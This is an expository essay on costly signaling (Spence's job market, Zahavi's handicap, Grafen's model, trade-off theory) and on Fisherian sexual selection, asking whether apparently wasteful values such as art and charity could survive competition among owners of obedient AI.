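# Costly signaling and sexual selection as reasons seemingly wasteful values persist

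## The argument that competition erases costly values, and the reply from signaling

Costly signaling is a way to convince others of something they cannot check for themselves, by doing something that takes so many resources that a pretender would lose by faking it. The peacock's tail is the standard example from biology, and the designer suit is a familiar human one. The idea also appears in a debate about the long-run future. People devote many resources to art, charity, play and display, which a stricter competitor could put into growth instead. Some writers conclude that competition will eventually remove these activities, or the people who care about them. Others reply that the benefits make up for the resources used, because the activities advertise health, wealth or loyalty to mates, allies and customers, who then favor the advertiser. Capable AI makes the debate more important, since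 it could speed up competition and change how competitors find out about one another.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) lists dancing, joking, poetry, parties, vacations, expensive clothes and sport among the things people do without any narrow practical use, and points out that people did many of them in the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch. Dancing persisted even though it took time away from foraging, which should have let wholly practical rivals displace the dancers. Either dancing brought some benefit, or selection was too weak to remove it. These two explanations imply opposite forecasts for a more competitive world.

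A signal is an act or trait that serves to change what others believe about something they cannot observe directly. For example, an expensive watch worn to a meeting about a loan signals wealth. Fitness in biology means success at leaving descendants. Bostrom extends reproductive success to include copied minds and the spread of organizations, and in that wider sense a trait is fit if it helps its bearers become more common relative to their rivals. A person values something for its own sake when she wants it as an end and would still want it if it brought no further benefit. A violinist can love music for its own sake even though a taste for music may have lasted because playing it wins admirers.

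### Hanson's dream time and Bostrom's drudges

The economist Robin Hanson made the pessimistic forecast in a 2009 blog post, "This is the Dream Time", reprinted in the collection *Our Motives*. Distant ancestors lived near subsistence, and their illusions rarely made them much worse off because their behavior mostly fitted the world they lived in. Industrial growth then outpaced population growth, and the surplus now protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. Rich people can live long and happily while acting on values that do nothing for their descendants. Hanson expects this to end because some groups, such as the Hutterites, already grow much faster than their neighbors. Unless a strong central power prevents it, such groups will in the long run outgrow the economy and pull income per person back toward subsistence, and behavior will again have to fit its surroundings. His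 forecast is about which values last, since he thinks people in that world will be basically happy.

Hanson considers signaling one of the causes of the waste. In this account, people evolved to show off their qualities while sincerely believing that they act for other reasons. They also evolved to show off more in good times, because allies and a reputation last until the next famine, whereas few physical investments do. These instincts respond to the whole industrial era as one very long good time, which is why there is so much leisure, medicine and charity. Hanson therefore agrees with defenders of the signaling reply about why people give to charity, but they disagree about how much of the giving would survive competition. In a 2010 post in the same collection, Hanson argues that stories and art must serve some function, because foragers would have evolved a resistance to them if they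 had merely wasted time. Taken together, the two posts suggest that competition would more likely reduce display to the level at which it is still useful than eliminate it.

Hanson's later posts describe the mechanism. One from 2019, also in *Our Motives*, holds that secure elites from Versailles to Google come to judge one another by beauty, wit and artistic taste, while famine raises the status of hunters and war that of warriors. If so, people in a harsher world could still compete for status, but at different things, and poetry might not be one of them. Hanson (2021), in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, guesses that humans evolved to infer their rank from their absolute wealth. Everyone in a rich society would then overrate their standing and invest in things that suit high rank, including art, travel and schooling, until evolution slowly corrected the error. The guess fits many trends of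 the industrial era, but Hanson already knew about those trends, so the fit is weak evidence.

*On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021), from the end of the same year, gives the starkest version of the argument. Hanson argues that with enough further selection, descendants, whether biological or artificial, will know that what they want is more descendants, because a simple explicit goal guides action across varied surroundings better than an opaque bundle of habits does. Anyone may refuse to compete, but those who do will make up a shrinking fraction of the future. Hanson imagines descendants who live among mobs that punish deviance. Selection would favor those who please the mob, but they would do so as a means of having more descendants. An audience that rewards art could work the same way, leaving plenty of artists who don't love art. In an addendum, Hanson allows that there may be equilibria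 in which maximizing reproduction also serves some other set of values, though they may be hard to maintain. The signaling reply is in effect a claim that one of these equilibria exists and holds.

Bostrom raises a similar concern by imagining a world of uploads, human minds copied into computers, whose population could double in days or less. The economy could not keep pace, so average income would fall until frequent copying became unaffordable. People now enjoy humor, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and the taste for these things was adaptive in the evolutionary past. In the upload economy, however, the fittest way of life might be drab, repetitive, unceasing work, a scenario Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". The workers may well be conscious, but they would have lost most of what made consciousness worth having. Bostrom does not predict this scenario but uses it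 to challenge the assumption that evolution tends toward the good. Bostrom is equally cautious in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), which suggests that a sullen fixation on avoiding mistakes might turn out to be the most productive attitude in most jobs, and that nobody knows it will not.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes at least one precedent for a change of this size that hardly anyone would have chosen, the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi also gives a reason, besides Hanson's point about wealth, why costly values seem to face so little pressure today. Technology has changed too fast for selection to take full effect at any one level of it, and if progress ever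 slows, there will be time for that to happen.

### Selection among the owners of obedient AI

Obedient AI might seem to solve this problem by doing the drudgery while its owners keep the poetry. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between values, labor, and the thing valued. When a parent hires a guard to protect sleeping children, the parent supplies the values, the guard supplies the labor, and the children are the thing valued. Bostrom's drudge could likewise be an AI that never cared for music, doing all the competitive labor while the values directing it stay human.

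This removes the pressure on the worker but not on the owner. AI-equipped competitors are people, firms or states whose capable AI systems faithfully pursue their owners' aims. Some will reinvest everything their systems earn, and others will spend part of it on cathedrals. Because the AI faithfully carries out either choice, those who reinvest everything will grow faster. States face the same problem in competing with each other. Bostrom notes that a power that protects play within its own borders still has rivals outside them, and may cut back in anticipation of being overtaken.

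The lover of art could copy the miser's strategy, reinvesting everything and buying the art at the end. Carlsmith discusses this reply as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and doubts that it always works. Some competitors may want nothing except growth ("locusts", in the talk), and they can use up resources for speed in ways that anyone with a later use for those resources would refuse. Even without such competitors, an owner who always defers spending keeps her share but has no art, and her charity never reaches anyone now alive. Once she starts to spend while rivals are still growing, her share starts to fall.

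Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this kind of selection under full automation. They predict that when labor no longer limits production, robots will stay useful no matter how many there are, and the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors will end up owning nearly everything. Not everyone accepts that humans in general would lose their influence to obedient machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either require AI with the wrong aims or end with power concentrated in a few people. The second outcome is compatible with the worry about costly values, since those people could be the ones who spent the least on anything but growth.

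### What a tenth spent on display costs

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year. The saver reinvests all of it. The patron spends a tenth of the return on display and so grows at 9%. If growth is continuous, the patron's share of their combined wealth after *t* years is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(0.01*t*))

which falls from 50% at the start to about 27% after a century and 12% after two.

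The display pays for itself only if it raises the patron's return to about 11.1%, since nine tenths of that is 10%. In general, an owner who spends a fraction *d* of a return *r* must raise the return to *r*/(1 − *d*) to keep pace, so an owner who spends half must double it.

Suppose instead that the economy grows much faster, and the saver's wealth doubles every month. If the patron still spends a tenth of the return, the loss that previously took a century takes a little over fourteen months.

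| Time at 10% a year | Time if the saver's wealth doubles monthly | Patron's share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 50% |
| 50 years | 7 months | 38% |
| 100 years | 14 months | 27% |
| 200 years | 29 months | 12% |
| 500 years | 6 years | 0.7% |

Faster growth changes how soon a patron's share falls, but display that costs a tenth of her return must still raise that return by a ninth to break even. It is more dangerous to patrons whose spending on display rises with their return than to those who spend a fixed share of their wealth. If a patron spends 1% of her wealth each year, the gap in growth rates stays at one percentage point however fast the economy grows. Her share still takes a century to fall to 27%, and in the fast economy she would break even by raising her return from 832% to 833% a year.

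The patron in the 10% economy still grows richer. After a century she has about 8,100 times her original wealth, and her budget for display has grown in proportion, while the saver has 22,000 times as much as at the start. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted": the losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the total. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the growth-maximizers would use up space and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile, and he doubts that the losers could protect their property forever. The figures above assume that they can. *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, points out that such projections tacitly require everyone to respect private property indefinitely and at any scale. Theft or conquest could ruin the patron much sooner,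 and a tax on capital could slow the saver's growth.

### The signaling reply

A costly habit can earn its keep in more than one way. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), argues that harsh competition produced human values to begin with: play and curiosity because learners have to explore, friendship and charity because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Millidge expects AI systems to develop something similar if, among other conditions, they have roughly equal power and remember how others have treated them. On that view play helps the player directly, whether or not anyone is watching. The signaling reply is narrower. It says that the return comes from an audience, and it rests on four premises:

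1. Art, charity, play and display exist at least partly because they signal.
2. AI-equipped competitors will still have hidden qualities to convey and someone to persuade.
3. Costly display will remain the best way to convey them.
4. The displays that survive will be ones that people still value for their own sake.

The reply needs all four conditions to hold. If art never depended on an audience, the survival of audiences does not protect it. If competitors find a way to convince each other with fewer resources, they will stop displaying. Competitors might also devote resources to display forever without any of them enjoying it.

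If the patron's display is only partly a signal, the reply is also weaker than it seems, because a rival can send the same signal for less money. Suppose the display raises her return to 11.1%, so that she keeps level with the saver, but only half of what she spends impresses anybody and the rest is for her own pleasure. A rival who buys only the impressive half earns the same 11.1% and grows at nearly 10.6%. Against that rival, the patron's share falls to about 36% in a century.

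Bostrom considered the signaling reply in 2004 and gave three reasons to doubt it. First, many of the showiest displays in nature serve to attract mates, and technologically mature life may reproduce without sex, as uploads would. Second, new methods of proof may replace display, such as auditors who inspect a claimed quality directly, as professional lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. Third, some costly displays have no evident worth in themselves, such as the potlatches of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

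## What makes a costly signal believable

In Bostrom's example, lenders trust bank statements more than Rolex watches. Whether anything can replace the watch as a signal of wealth depends on why people believed it. A poor borrower doesn't buy the watch because of what it would cost him, and the price a rich borrower pays doesn't affect that decision. The usual explanation, that only a rich person can afford to waste so much money, is nearly right but doesn't separate these two costs. Economists and biologists took decades to distinguish them, and the difference matters to whether honest display has to be wasteful.

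### Spence's job market

The economist Michael Spence published the standard model in 1973. It assumes that employers can observe an applicant's education but not their ability. It also assumes that education teaches nothing useful, but that able people need less money, time and effort to acquire it.

Suppose that a less able worker produces 1 and a more able worker produces 2, and that competition forces employers to pay workers what they expect them to produce. An amount of education *y* costs the less able worker *y* and the more able worker *y*/2. Employers expect 2 from anyone who has acquired *y*, and 1 from everyone else. Nobody gains by studying more than *y* or by stopping partway, so each worker acquires either *y* or no education.

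In this example, employers pay 2 to workers who acquire a signal at the required level, *y*, and 1 to those who don't. The signal costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. The less able worker who acquires it nets 2 − *y*, which is no better than 1 if *y* is at least 1. The able worker nets 2 − *y*/2, which is no worse than 1 if *y* is at most 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the able workers to acquire the signal.

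| Required education | Less able worker's net pay if educated | Able worker's net pay if educated | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Both |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Able only (the less able are indifferent) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Able only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Able only (but they are indifferent) |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

Within that range, everyone with the required education produces 2, so employers have no reason to revise their expectations, and workers no reason to change their choices. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. With a requirement of 0.5, everyone would study, employers would pay 2 for workers who produce less than that on average, and the arrangement would not last.

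In a pooling equilibrium, everyone sends the same signal, so employers learn nothing from it. Suppose half the workers are able. If employers ignore education, they pay everyone the average, 1.5, and nobody studies. Less able workers earn 0.5 more than they would under separation, and able workers do as well as they would under the lowest education requirement that separates the two groups. If more than half of the workers are able, the average wage exceeds 1.5 and every worker is better off without the signal.

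Pooling can also be wasteful, since a costly signal can persist even when it conveys no information. Suppose employers pay 1.5 to anyone with an education level of 0.5 and only 1 to anyone without it. Everyone then has enough reason to study, though the less able only break even, and employers learn nothing about ability from the diploma.

The model depends on the gap between the two signaling costs, *y* and *y*/2. Penn and Számadó (2019) recount in *The Handicap Principle* that Spence held that a signal can distinguish applicants only if it costs the more productive ones less to send. Spence set aside traits that applicants cannot fake, such as height, as uninteresting.

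### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

Biologists found the same problem in animals. A male bird gains by looking healthier than he is, so a female has reason to distrust his plumage. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's train is trustworthy because it endangers the peacock. A weak male who grew a long train would die before he could breed, so a male who survives with one must be strong. Zahavi later argued that the waste itself makes the signal reliable, a claim known as the handicap principle. He also argued that signals evolve under a special "signal selection" that favors waste over efficiency.

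Richard Dawkins objected that by Zahavi's logic selection should favor males with one leg and one eye, and three early mathematical models of Zahavi's test failed to support it. In 1977 Zahavi replied to his critics with what Penn and Számadó regard as a different idea. He argued that each male adjusts his display to his own condition, and that a display of a given size is less of a burden to a strong male. In the 1975 version weak males take the test and die, but the 1977 version applies Spence's reasoning to birds, so weak males grow a modest train because a grand one would not be worth it to them.

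Alan Grafen turned that reasoning into a mathematical model in 1990. In his worked example, a male of quality *q* (a number between 0 and 1) who advertises at level *a* has the fitness

fitness = *p*^*r* × *q*^*a*

where *p* measures how favorably females respond, *r* is a constant, *p*^*r* is his reproductive success and *q*^*a* is his chance of surviving. Take a strong male with *q* = 0.7 and a weak one with *q* = 0.5. Raising the advertisement from 1 to 2 cuts the strong male's chance of survival from 70% to 49% and the weak male's from 50% to 25%. To come out ahead, the strong male needs his reproductive success to rise by more than 43%, while the weak male needs his to more than double. If females respond with an increase of 60%, only the strong male will make the move.

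Grafen's honest outcome requires that a larger signal cost a low-quality sender more at the margin. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) borrows an example in which adding one more eyespot to 100 reduces a good peacock's survival less than a poor peacock's. The biologist Thomas Getty pointed out that this wording fits only when costs and benefits are added together, whereas survival and mating success multiply. The numbers above support his point. If both males go from level 2 to level 3, the strong one loses 15 percentage points of survival and the weak one only 12.5, but those losses are 30% of the strong male's remaining chance of survival and half of the weak male's. In Getty's more general version, the extra display must bring the better male a larger net gain in fitness.

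Grafen went further, concluding that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap and that honesty requires waste. Leading biologists accepted this conclusion. Dawkins changed his mind, and John Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting. The handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals in animals, and anthropologists and psychologists borrowed it to explain human generosity, ritual and luxury.

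### The cost paid and the cost of faking

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own equations. The equations restrict how a male's fitness changes when he signals slightly more or less than he should, but not how much fitness an honest male loses in total by signaling. Grafen got a positive total by separately assuming that the lowest-quality males lose none. That assumption may well be realistic, but it plays no part in making the signal honest.

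Spence's education example shows that a cost to honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient for a signal to be believed. If the required education is 1.5, the diploma costs able workers 0.75 and less able workers 1.5, in return for a raise of 1, so only the able get it. If it were free for the able but still cost the others 1.5, the less able would face the same choice and still stay away. The diploma would sort workers perfectly even if able people enjoyed studying so much that it was worth 0.25 to them in itself, making its cost negative. But if it cost everyone 0.75, both types would buy it and it would reveal nothing, even though the able would pay the same as in the first case.

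Effortless signals of this kind can be honest even between enemies. In a 1985 model by the biologist Magnus Enquist, two animals about to fight over food can each give one of two calls, neither of which takes any effort. A weak animal that gives the call of a strong one will scare off other weak animals, but sooner or later it will face a strong one and get hurt. If the expected harm outweighs the extra food, weak animals call honestly.

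Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general case. A sender of quality *q* asks a receiver for an amount *z* of something, such as food from a parent, and the receiver would ideally give a sender of that quality the amount *ẑ*. Left alone, the sender would usually ask for more. Let *B* be the sender's benefit from getting *z*. The trade-off function *T* is whatever signaling adds to that benefit or subtracts from it, and the signal is honest if *T* makes *ẑ* the best request for the sender too. When benefits and costs add up, every function that does this near the honest request has the form

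*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

where *B*′ and *B*″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit, and *ε* is any positive number. The middle term cancels the sender's temptation to ask for a bit more. The squared term makes any departure from the honest request a net loss, in either direction. *D*(*q*) is all that remains when the sender asks for exactly *ẑ*, so it is the price of honesty, and nothing in the conditions for honesty restricts it. It can be a cost, zero, or a bonus.

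For example, suppose each unit of food is worth 1 to a chick, and the parent wants to give 1 unit to a less hungry chick and 2 units to a hungrier one. Let *ε* be 1 and *D* be zero. The hungrier chick asks for 2 units and loses nothing by asking. If the less hungry chick asks for 2, it gains one more unit of food but loses 2 by signaling, so it is worse off by 1.

When survival and reproduction are multiplied, as in Grafen's model, the terms depend on one another, but Számadó and colleagues show that free and even profitable honest signals still exist. They also identify the two assumptions that made honest signals costly in the older models: a larger signal always costs more, and the lowest-quality senders send no signal and bear no cost. Both seem reasonable for many real displays. A bigger cathedral, for example, takes more stone. So the proof doesn't settle how many honest signals have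 low costs in practice. It also assumes an honest equilibrium without showing that senders and receivers would ever reach one.

The peacock has turned out to be a poor example of a handicap. In the studies that Számadó and colleagues cite, the train does not hinder the bird's movement, and males with longer trains take off faster. This would be expected if strong males carry their trains easily, though a train could still get a bird killed in ways unrelated to movement.

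### An experiment with priced signals

Experimenters can set the price of a signal for people, though nobody can easily change how much a train burdens a peacock. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) describes such an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer secretly made some players high-quality senders and others low-quality senders. A sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. Any sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

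The researchers varied two costs independently. The first was the cost to high-quality senders of using the "high" symbol. They either paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received 100. The second was the extra cost of switching from the low symbol to the high one, which was zero for everyone, 1,500 for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Because the prize is 1,200, the last case is the only one in which switching is profitable for high-quality senders but not for low-quality ones. Each group played three of the nine combinations, for 20 rounds each.

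| Condition | Honest signals | Receivers' decisions that followed the signal | Receivers' decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost for the high symbol | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Same extra cost for everyone | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Higher extra cost for low-quality senders | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| High-quality senders receive 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| High-quality senders pay nothing | 57% | 55% | 53% |
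| High-quality senders pay 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |

Guessing would produce about 50% in every column. Honesty rose clearly only when faking cost low-quality senders more than high-quality senders. The amount honest senders paid made no significant difference. Számadó and colleagues found the most honesty in a condition where high-quality senders faced that favorable trade-off and received money for signaling.

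The results only partly matched the theory. Even under conditions where the theory predicts honesty, receivers chose correctly only 58% of the time, and about 65% of high-quality senders were using the high symbol by the last rounds, when all of them should have been. Players also rotated among the roles, which gave everyone some interest in an honest system and may explain the slight honesty where the theory predicts none. The experiment varied the cost to honest senders by only 200 forints, but the extra cost of faking by 1,500. It is therefore good evidence that people can trust a signal that honest senders profit from sending, but weaker evidence that a large cost to honest senders would have no effect.

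### Display as a balanced investment

Fromhage and Henshaw explain why Getty's general condition, though abstract, should often hold in nature. They treat quality as a budget that an animal divides between attracting mates and staying alive. Fitness is the product of mating success and survival, so investing more in one does little if the other is very low, just as lengthening a very narrow rectangle adds little area. An animal with a bigger budget therefore usually does best by putting more into both, which lets an observer infer the size of the whole budget from the display alone.

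In one of their examples, spending *u* on display brings mating success of 1.5*u* − 0.7*u*², and each unit of the remaining budget adds one unit of survival. If fitness were the sum of the two, every male would spend 0.36 on display whatever his budget, so the display would reveal nothing about him. If fitness is the product, a male with a budget of 1 should spend 0.43 and a male with a budget of 2 should spend 0.69. The display is now honest because males with bigger budgets spend more on it. The spending isn't wasteful either, since each male divides his budget in the way that leaves the most descendants.

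Costly signals can become unreliable when a large investment in survival brings far more benefit per unit than a small one. The animals with the most resources may then invest in survival and display less than those with fewer resources. Signals can also become unreliable when animals are likely to die soon and have little to lose by exaggerating. This may explain why parasitized fruit flies court more than healthy ones and why hungry male sticklebacks show brighter colors.

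Both exceptions make the model less reassuring about patrons and savers than about peacocks. A firm's display costs and rewards are both in money, so they add together, and when they do, balance doesn't guarantee honesty. If large fortunes earn better returns than small ones, the richest owners may have the most reason to cut back on display.

### How defenders of costly signaling reply

Defenders reply that the theory was always about the cost of faking. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry wrote in 2014 that the fundamental element of costly signaling theory is the potential cost of a dishonest signal. On their account, the theory covers both signals that are costly for honest senders and signals that cost them almost nothing but stay honest because, for example, others punish liars. In 2025, Falk and colleagues still used "handicap" for any mechanism in which costs or benefits differ between senders.

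Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) quote both passages in *A general signalling theory* and reject the compromise. They want to replace both "handicap" and "costly signaling" with signaling trade-offs, in which a sender gives up some of one thing, such as safety, to get more of another, such as mates. They argue that the wording matters because the old vocabulary led biologists to spend decades measuring how much energy animals put into signals, when a test of honesty would have to measure how the benefits and costs of a slightly larger signal differ between strong and weak animals. They also stress that a cost deters a faker only if it outweighs what the faker stands to gain, so some deceptive signals are very costly. For example, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lead a predator away from its nest accepts a real risk because protecting its chicks is worth more.

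Számadó is an author of the critique, the general solution, the experiment and the 2025 paper, so their conclusions are not independent. But Fromhage and Henshaw, working separately, also hold that honest signals need no realized cost so long as dishonesty is costly, and Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry concede this. The remaining dispute is mostly about the name of the theory and what biologists should measure. The defenders' usage still works if "costly" refers to the cost of faking, but it does not follow that honest senders must waste resources.

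### Why honest display need not stay wasteful

Competition can lower the cost of an honest signal. Suppose most employers in Spence's model require an education level of 1.9, and one accepts 1.1. Less able workers still won't get the education, since they would net 0.9 with it and 1 without it. Able workers earn the same wage of 2 but spend 0.55 on education instead of 0.95, so they all apply to the lenient employer, and the others must lower their requirements or lose them. The requirement stops falling at 1, the lowest level that deters fakers.

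At that point, studying still costs honest workers 0.5, because it costs them half as much as it costs the others. If it cost them a tenth as much, the requirement would still be 1, but they would pay only 0.1. The remaining waste depends on how well the signal separates honest signalers from pretenders. A display that is nearly as easy for pretenders as for honest signalers must be very large to be believable, while one that pretenders find almost impossible can be small.

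This counts against any version of the signaling reply that treats waste as the source of trust. Penn and Számadó make a related complaint about Thorstein Veblen, the economist who coined "conspicuous consumption" for spending meant to be seen. They say he never explained why the rich do not impress people with expensive things that are also useful, since the poor could not afford those either. If endowing a hospital or building a power station would convince a patron's audience as well as building a cathedral would, and also earn her something, she has no reason as a signaler to prefer the cathedral.

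Wasteful conventions can survive for a long time. No single worker can lower the requirement if every employer reads a lesser diploma as a sign of low ability. Display that is efficient for each sender may still be wasteful for the group, as when most workers are able and all would be better off if nobody studied. Fromhage and Henshaw compare this to trees, which each have to grow tall because their neighbors do.

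The same reasoning gives a more favorable account of art than the handicap principle did. A violinist who loves music practices for pleasure, so acquiring her skill is less of a burden to her than to someone who hates practicing and wants only admiration. If listeners take her playing as evidence of patience or talent, her love of music makes her a more efficient signaler than a rival who merely endures the practice. She keeps this advantage only as long as the rival has no easier way to sound as good, such as having an AI system play for him.

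## How sexual selection produces costly display

A listener may value a violinist's playing as evidence of patience or talent, or she may simply like the sound. Signaling theory explains only the first reason. Biologists who study mating have worked out how both kinds of taste could evolve, and how either could lead to displays that shorten an animal's life.

Sexual selection is selection through differences in success at getting mates. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin described two kinds of sexual struggle. In one, animals (usually males) drive away or kill their rivals. In the other, they compete to charm the opposite sex, which chooses among them.

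### Rivals, providers and existing tastes

Contests between rivals can favor weapons and displays without any mate choice. Antlers and spurs spread as long as the matings they win outweigh the injuries from fighting and the food needed to grow them. A showy trait can also win a contest without a fight, if an intruder retreats at the sight of it. The model in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* shows that such displays can escalate without limit under some genetic conditions, if males adjust their aggression to how their own signals compare with their opponents'. The geneticist R. A. Fisher had thought that these displays would rarely become extravagant, because rivals gain by ignoring everything except real strength.

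Where females do choose, the simplest reason is that some males offer more food, a better territory or more help with the young. A female who picks a good provider raises more offspring, so selection favors her preference directly. But Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012) point out in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* that a male who advertises that he is a good father may attract so many females that each gets little of his care, and that an unattractive male with a single mate may then be the better provider.

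A preference can also exist before the display it favors. Senses that evolved for finding food and avoiding danger may also happen to respond strongly to a certain color or shape. A male who develops that trait then gets more attention. Kuijper and colleagues describe simulations of simple sensory systems in which a preference for symmetric mates evolved as a by-product. Biologists don't know how long such a preference would last if it led females to worse mates.

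### Indicators of good genes

A peacock gives his mate nothing but sperm. According to the indicator view, which Zahavi made prominent, she benefits from choosing a male with an elaborate train because it indicates good condition, which is partly heritable, so her chicks will be healthier.

If every female picks the best males, those males' genes should spread until all males are equally good and females gain nothing by choosing. Biologists call this problem the lek paradox, after leks, the display grounds where males of some bird species gather. A possible answer is that a male's condition depends on so many genes that new harmful mutations keep arising and males never become equal.

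The benefit of choosing may also be small. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, explain that it depends on a long chain of links from the preference to the ornament and from the ornament to the male's overall fitness. If any link is weak, the benefit is small, and even a modest loss of time or safety could outweigh it. They consider it unsettled whether the loss does outweigh the benefit, partly because animals may evolve preferences specific enough to avoid most of the loss.

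### Fisher's process in a model with two genes

Fisher proposed in 1915 that a preference for an ornament could spread even if the ornament revealed nothing about its bearer. Once enough females prefer long tails, for whatever reason, long-tailed males get more mates. A female who chooses one will tend to have long-tailed sons, who attract more mates in turn, and daughters who share her preference. Biologists doubted this for decades, until Russell Lande in 1981 and Mark Kirkpatrick in 1982 modeled it mathematically.

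In Kirkpatrick's model, one gene determines whether a male has an ornament, and another determines whether a female prefers ornamented males. Suppose the ornament halves a male's chance of surviving to breed, and a choosy female who meets one male of each kind is four times as likely to mate with the ornamented one. Start with 120 young males, half of them ornamented, and 120 females, half of them choosy. Thirty ornamented and 60 plain males survive. If each female mates once, the choosy females have 40 matings with ornamented males and 20 with plain ones, while the other females, who choose at random, have 20 with ornamented males and 40 with plain ones. Each kind of male therefore gets 60 matings. An ornamented male is half as likely to survive but gets twice as many mates if he does, so the ornament neither spreads nor declines.

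The same balance is possible with other numbers. If fewer than a third of females are choosy, the ornament disappears, and if more than two thirds are, every male ends up with it. For each share in between, some proportion of ornamented males is in balance. These combinations form a line of equilibria, and selection doesn't favor any point over another.

The example also shows how the two genes become correlated. Choosy females are twice as likely as the others to mate with an ornamented male, so their offspring often inherit both genes, even if the genes are on different chromosomes. If the ornament spreads, the preference spreads with it, although choosing does not improve a female's own survival or fertility.

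### Lande's model and the condition for a runaway

Lande's model has tails of any length and preferences of any strength, each affected by many genes. Let *z* be the average tail length, measured from the length that is best for survival, and *y* the average preference. In each generation they change by

Δ*z* = ½*Gβ* and Δ*y* = ½*Bβ*

where *β* is the net force of selection on tails, *G* is the inherited variation in tail length, and *B* measures how strongly genes for long tails and for preferring them occur together. The halves appear because selection acts only on males. Nothing selects for the preference itself, which changes only because of *B*.

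In one version of the model, females prefer tails that are *y* longer than average, and

*β* = *by* − *cz*

where *b* is the strength of sexual selection and *c* the strength of selection for survival. Tails stop changing when the two forces are equal, which again gives a line of equilibria.

Suppose *b* is 1, *c* is 2, tails start at the best length for survival, and females prefer tails 4 cm longer than average. The net force starts at 4, so tails grow. If *B*/*G* is 0.5, each extra centimeter of tail increases the preference by half a centimeter. This adds 0.5 to the force from mating and 2 to the opposing force from survival, so growth stops once tails are about 2.7 cm longer than is best for survival. If *B*/*G* is 3, each centimeter adds 3 to the force from mating and only 2 to the opposing force, so the net force increases and tails grow ever faster. This is Fisher's runaway, and it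 happens whenever *B*/*G* is greater than *c*/*b*.

The equations set no limit on a runaway, though Fisher expected deaths among the most ornamented males to stop it eventually. Mead and Arnold suspect that the stable case is more common in nature, since a runaway requires more extreme genetic values. The stable case still leaves males with tails longer than is best for their survival. It also lets chance move a population along the line of equilibria, so females in two isolated populations of the same species could come to prefer quite different tails.

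### How a small cost of choosing removes the ornament

Both models assume that choosing a mate does a female no harm. In practice, inspecting several males takes time and risks meeting a predator. In the example with two genes, an ornamented son gives his mother, on average, as many grandchildren as a plain one, so she gets no benefit to offset a loss. If choosy females produced 1% fewer eggs, their share of all females would fall from half to a third within about 140 generations, and the ornament would then disappear. Kuijper and colleagues conclude that in the basic models even the slightest reduction in fitness from choosing has this effect.

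Some additions to the models allow the ornament to persist. Mutations are more likely to spoil a long, intricate tail than to improve it, so they keep pushing average tail length below the point of balance. Males with longer tails then have a net advantage, which their sons inherit, so choosy mothers get some benefit. A steady arrival of males with smaller ornaments has the same effect. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, found that even a runaway is possible when choosing is costly, provided that the females with the strongest preferences reliably mate with the most ornamented males.

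These forces may still be weak. In *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023) examined whether preferences would grow stronger if choosing had no cost. In their model with separate genes, preferences did grow stronger, but a stronger preference needed thousands of generations to take over even in favorable cases. Chance could easily outweigh this trend in populations of moderate size. They also cite comparisons between species showing that elaborate traits often disappear.

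The evidence from animals covers only part of the theory. Mead and Arnold list studies of the genetic link between preference and ornament in fruit flies, stalk-eyed flies, crickets, guppies and sticklebacks. In 2004 they knew of no measurements of how strongly selection acts directly on preferences, and that strength determines whether an arbitrary taste can last.

### Whether beauty is evidence of anything

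The ornithologist Richard Prum argues that much animal beauty is arbitrary, meaning that animals evolved to find it attractive and it reveals nothing else. *Darwin Versus Wallace* recounts that he wants biologists to treat the models of Lande and Kirkpatrick as the null hypothesis. Anyone who believes that an ornament indicates health would then have to show that it does. The obvious weakness of this proposal is that the null hypothesis assumes that choosing a mate doesn't reduce the chooser's fitness, which is probably rarely true. But the indicator view shouldn't be the default either, since the benefits it proposes may also be too small to make up for the loss of fitness from choosing.

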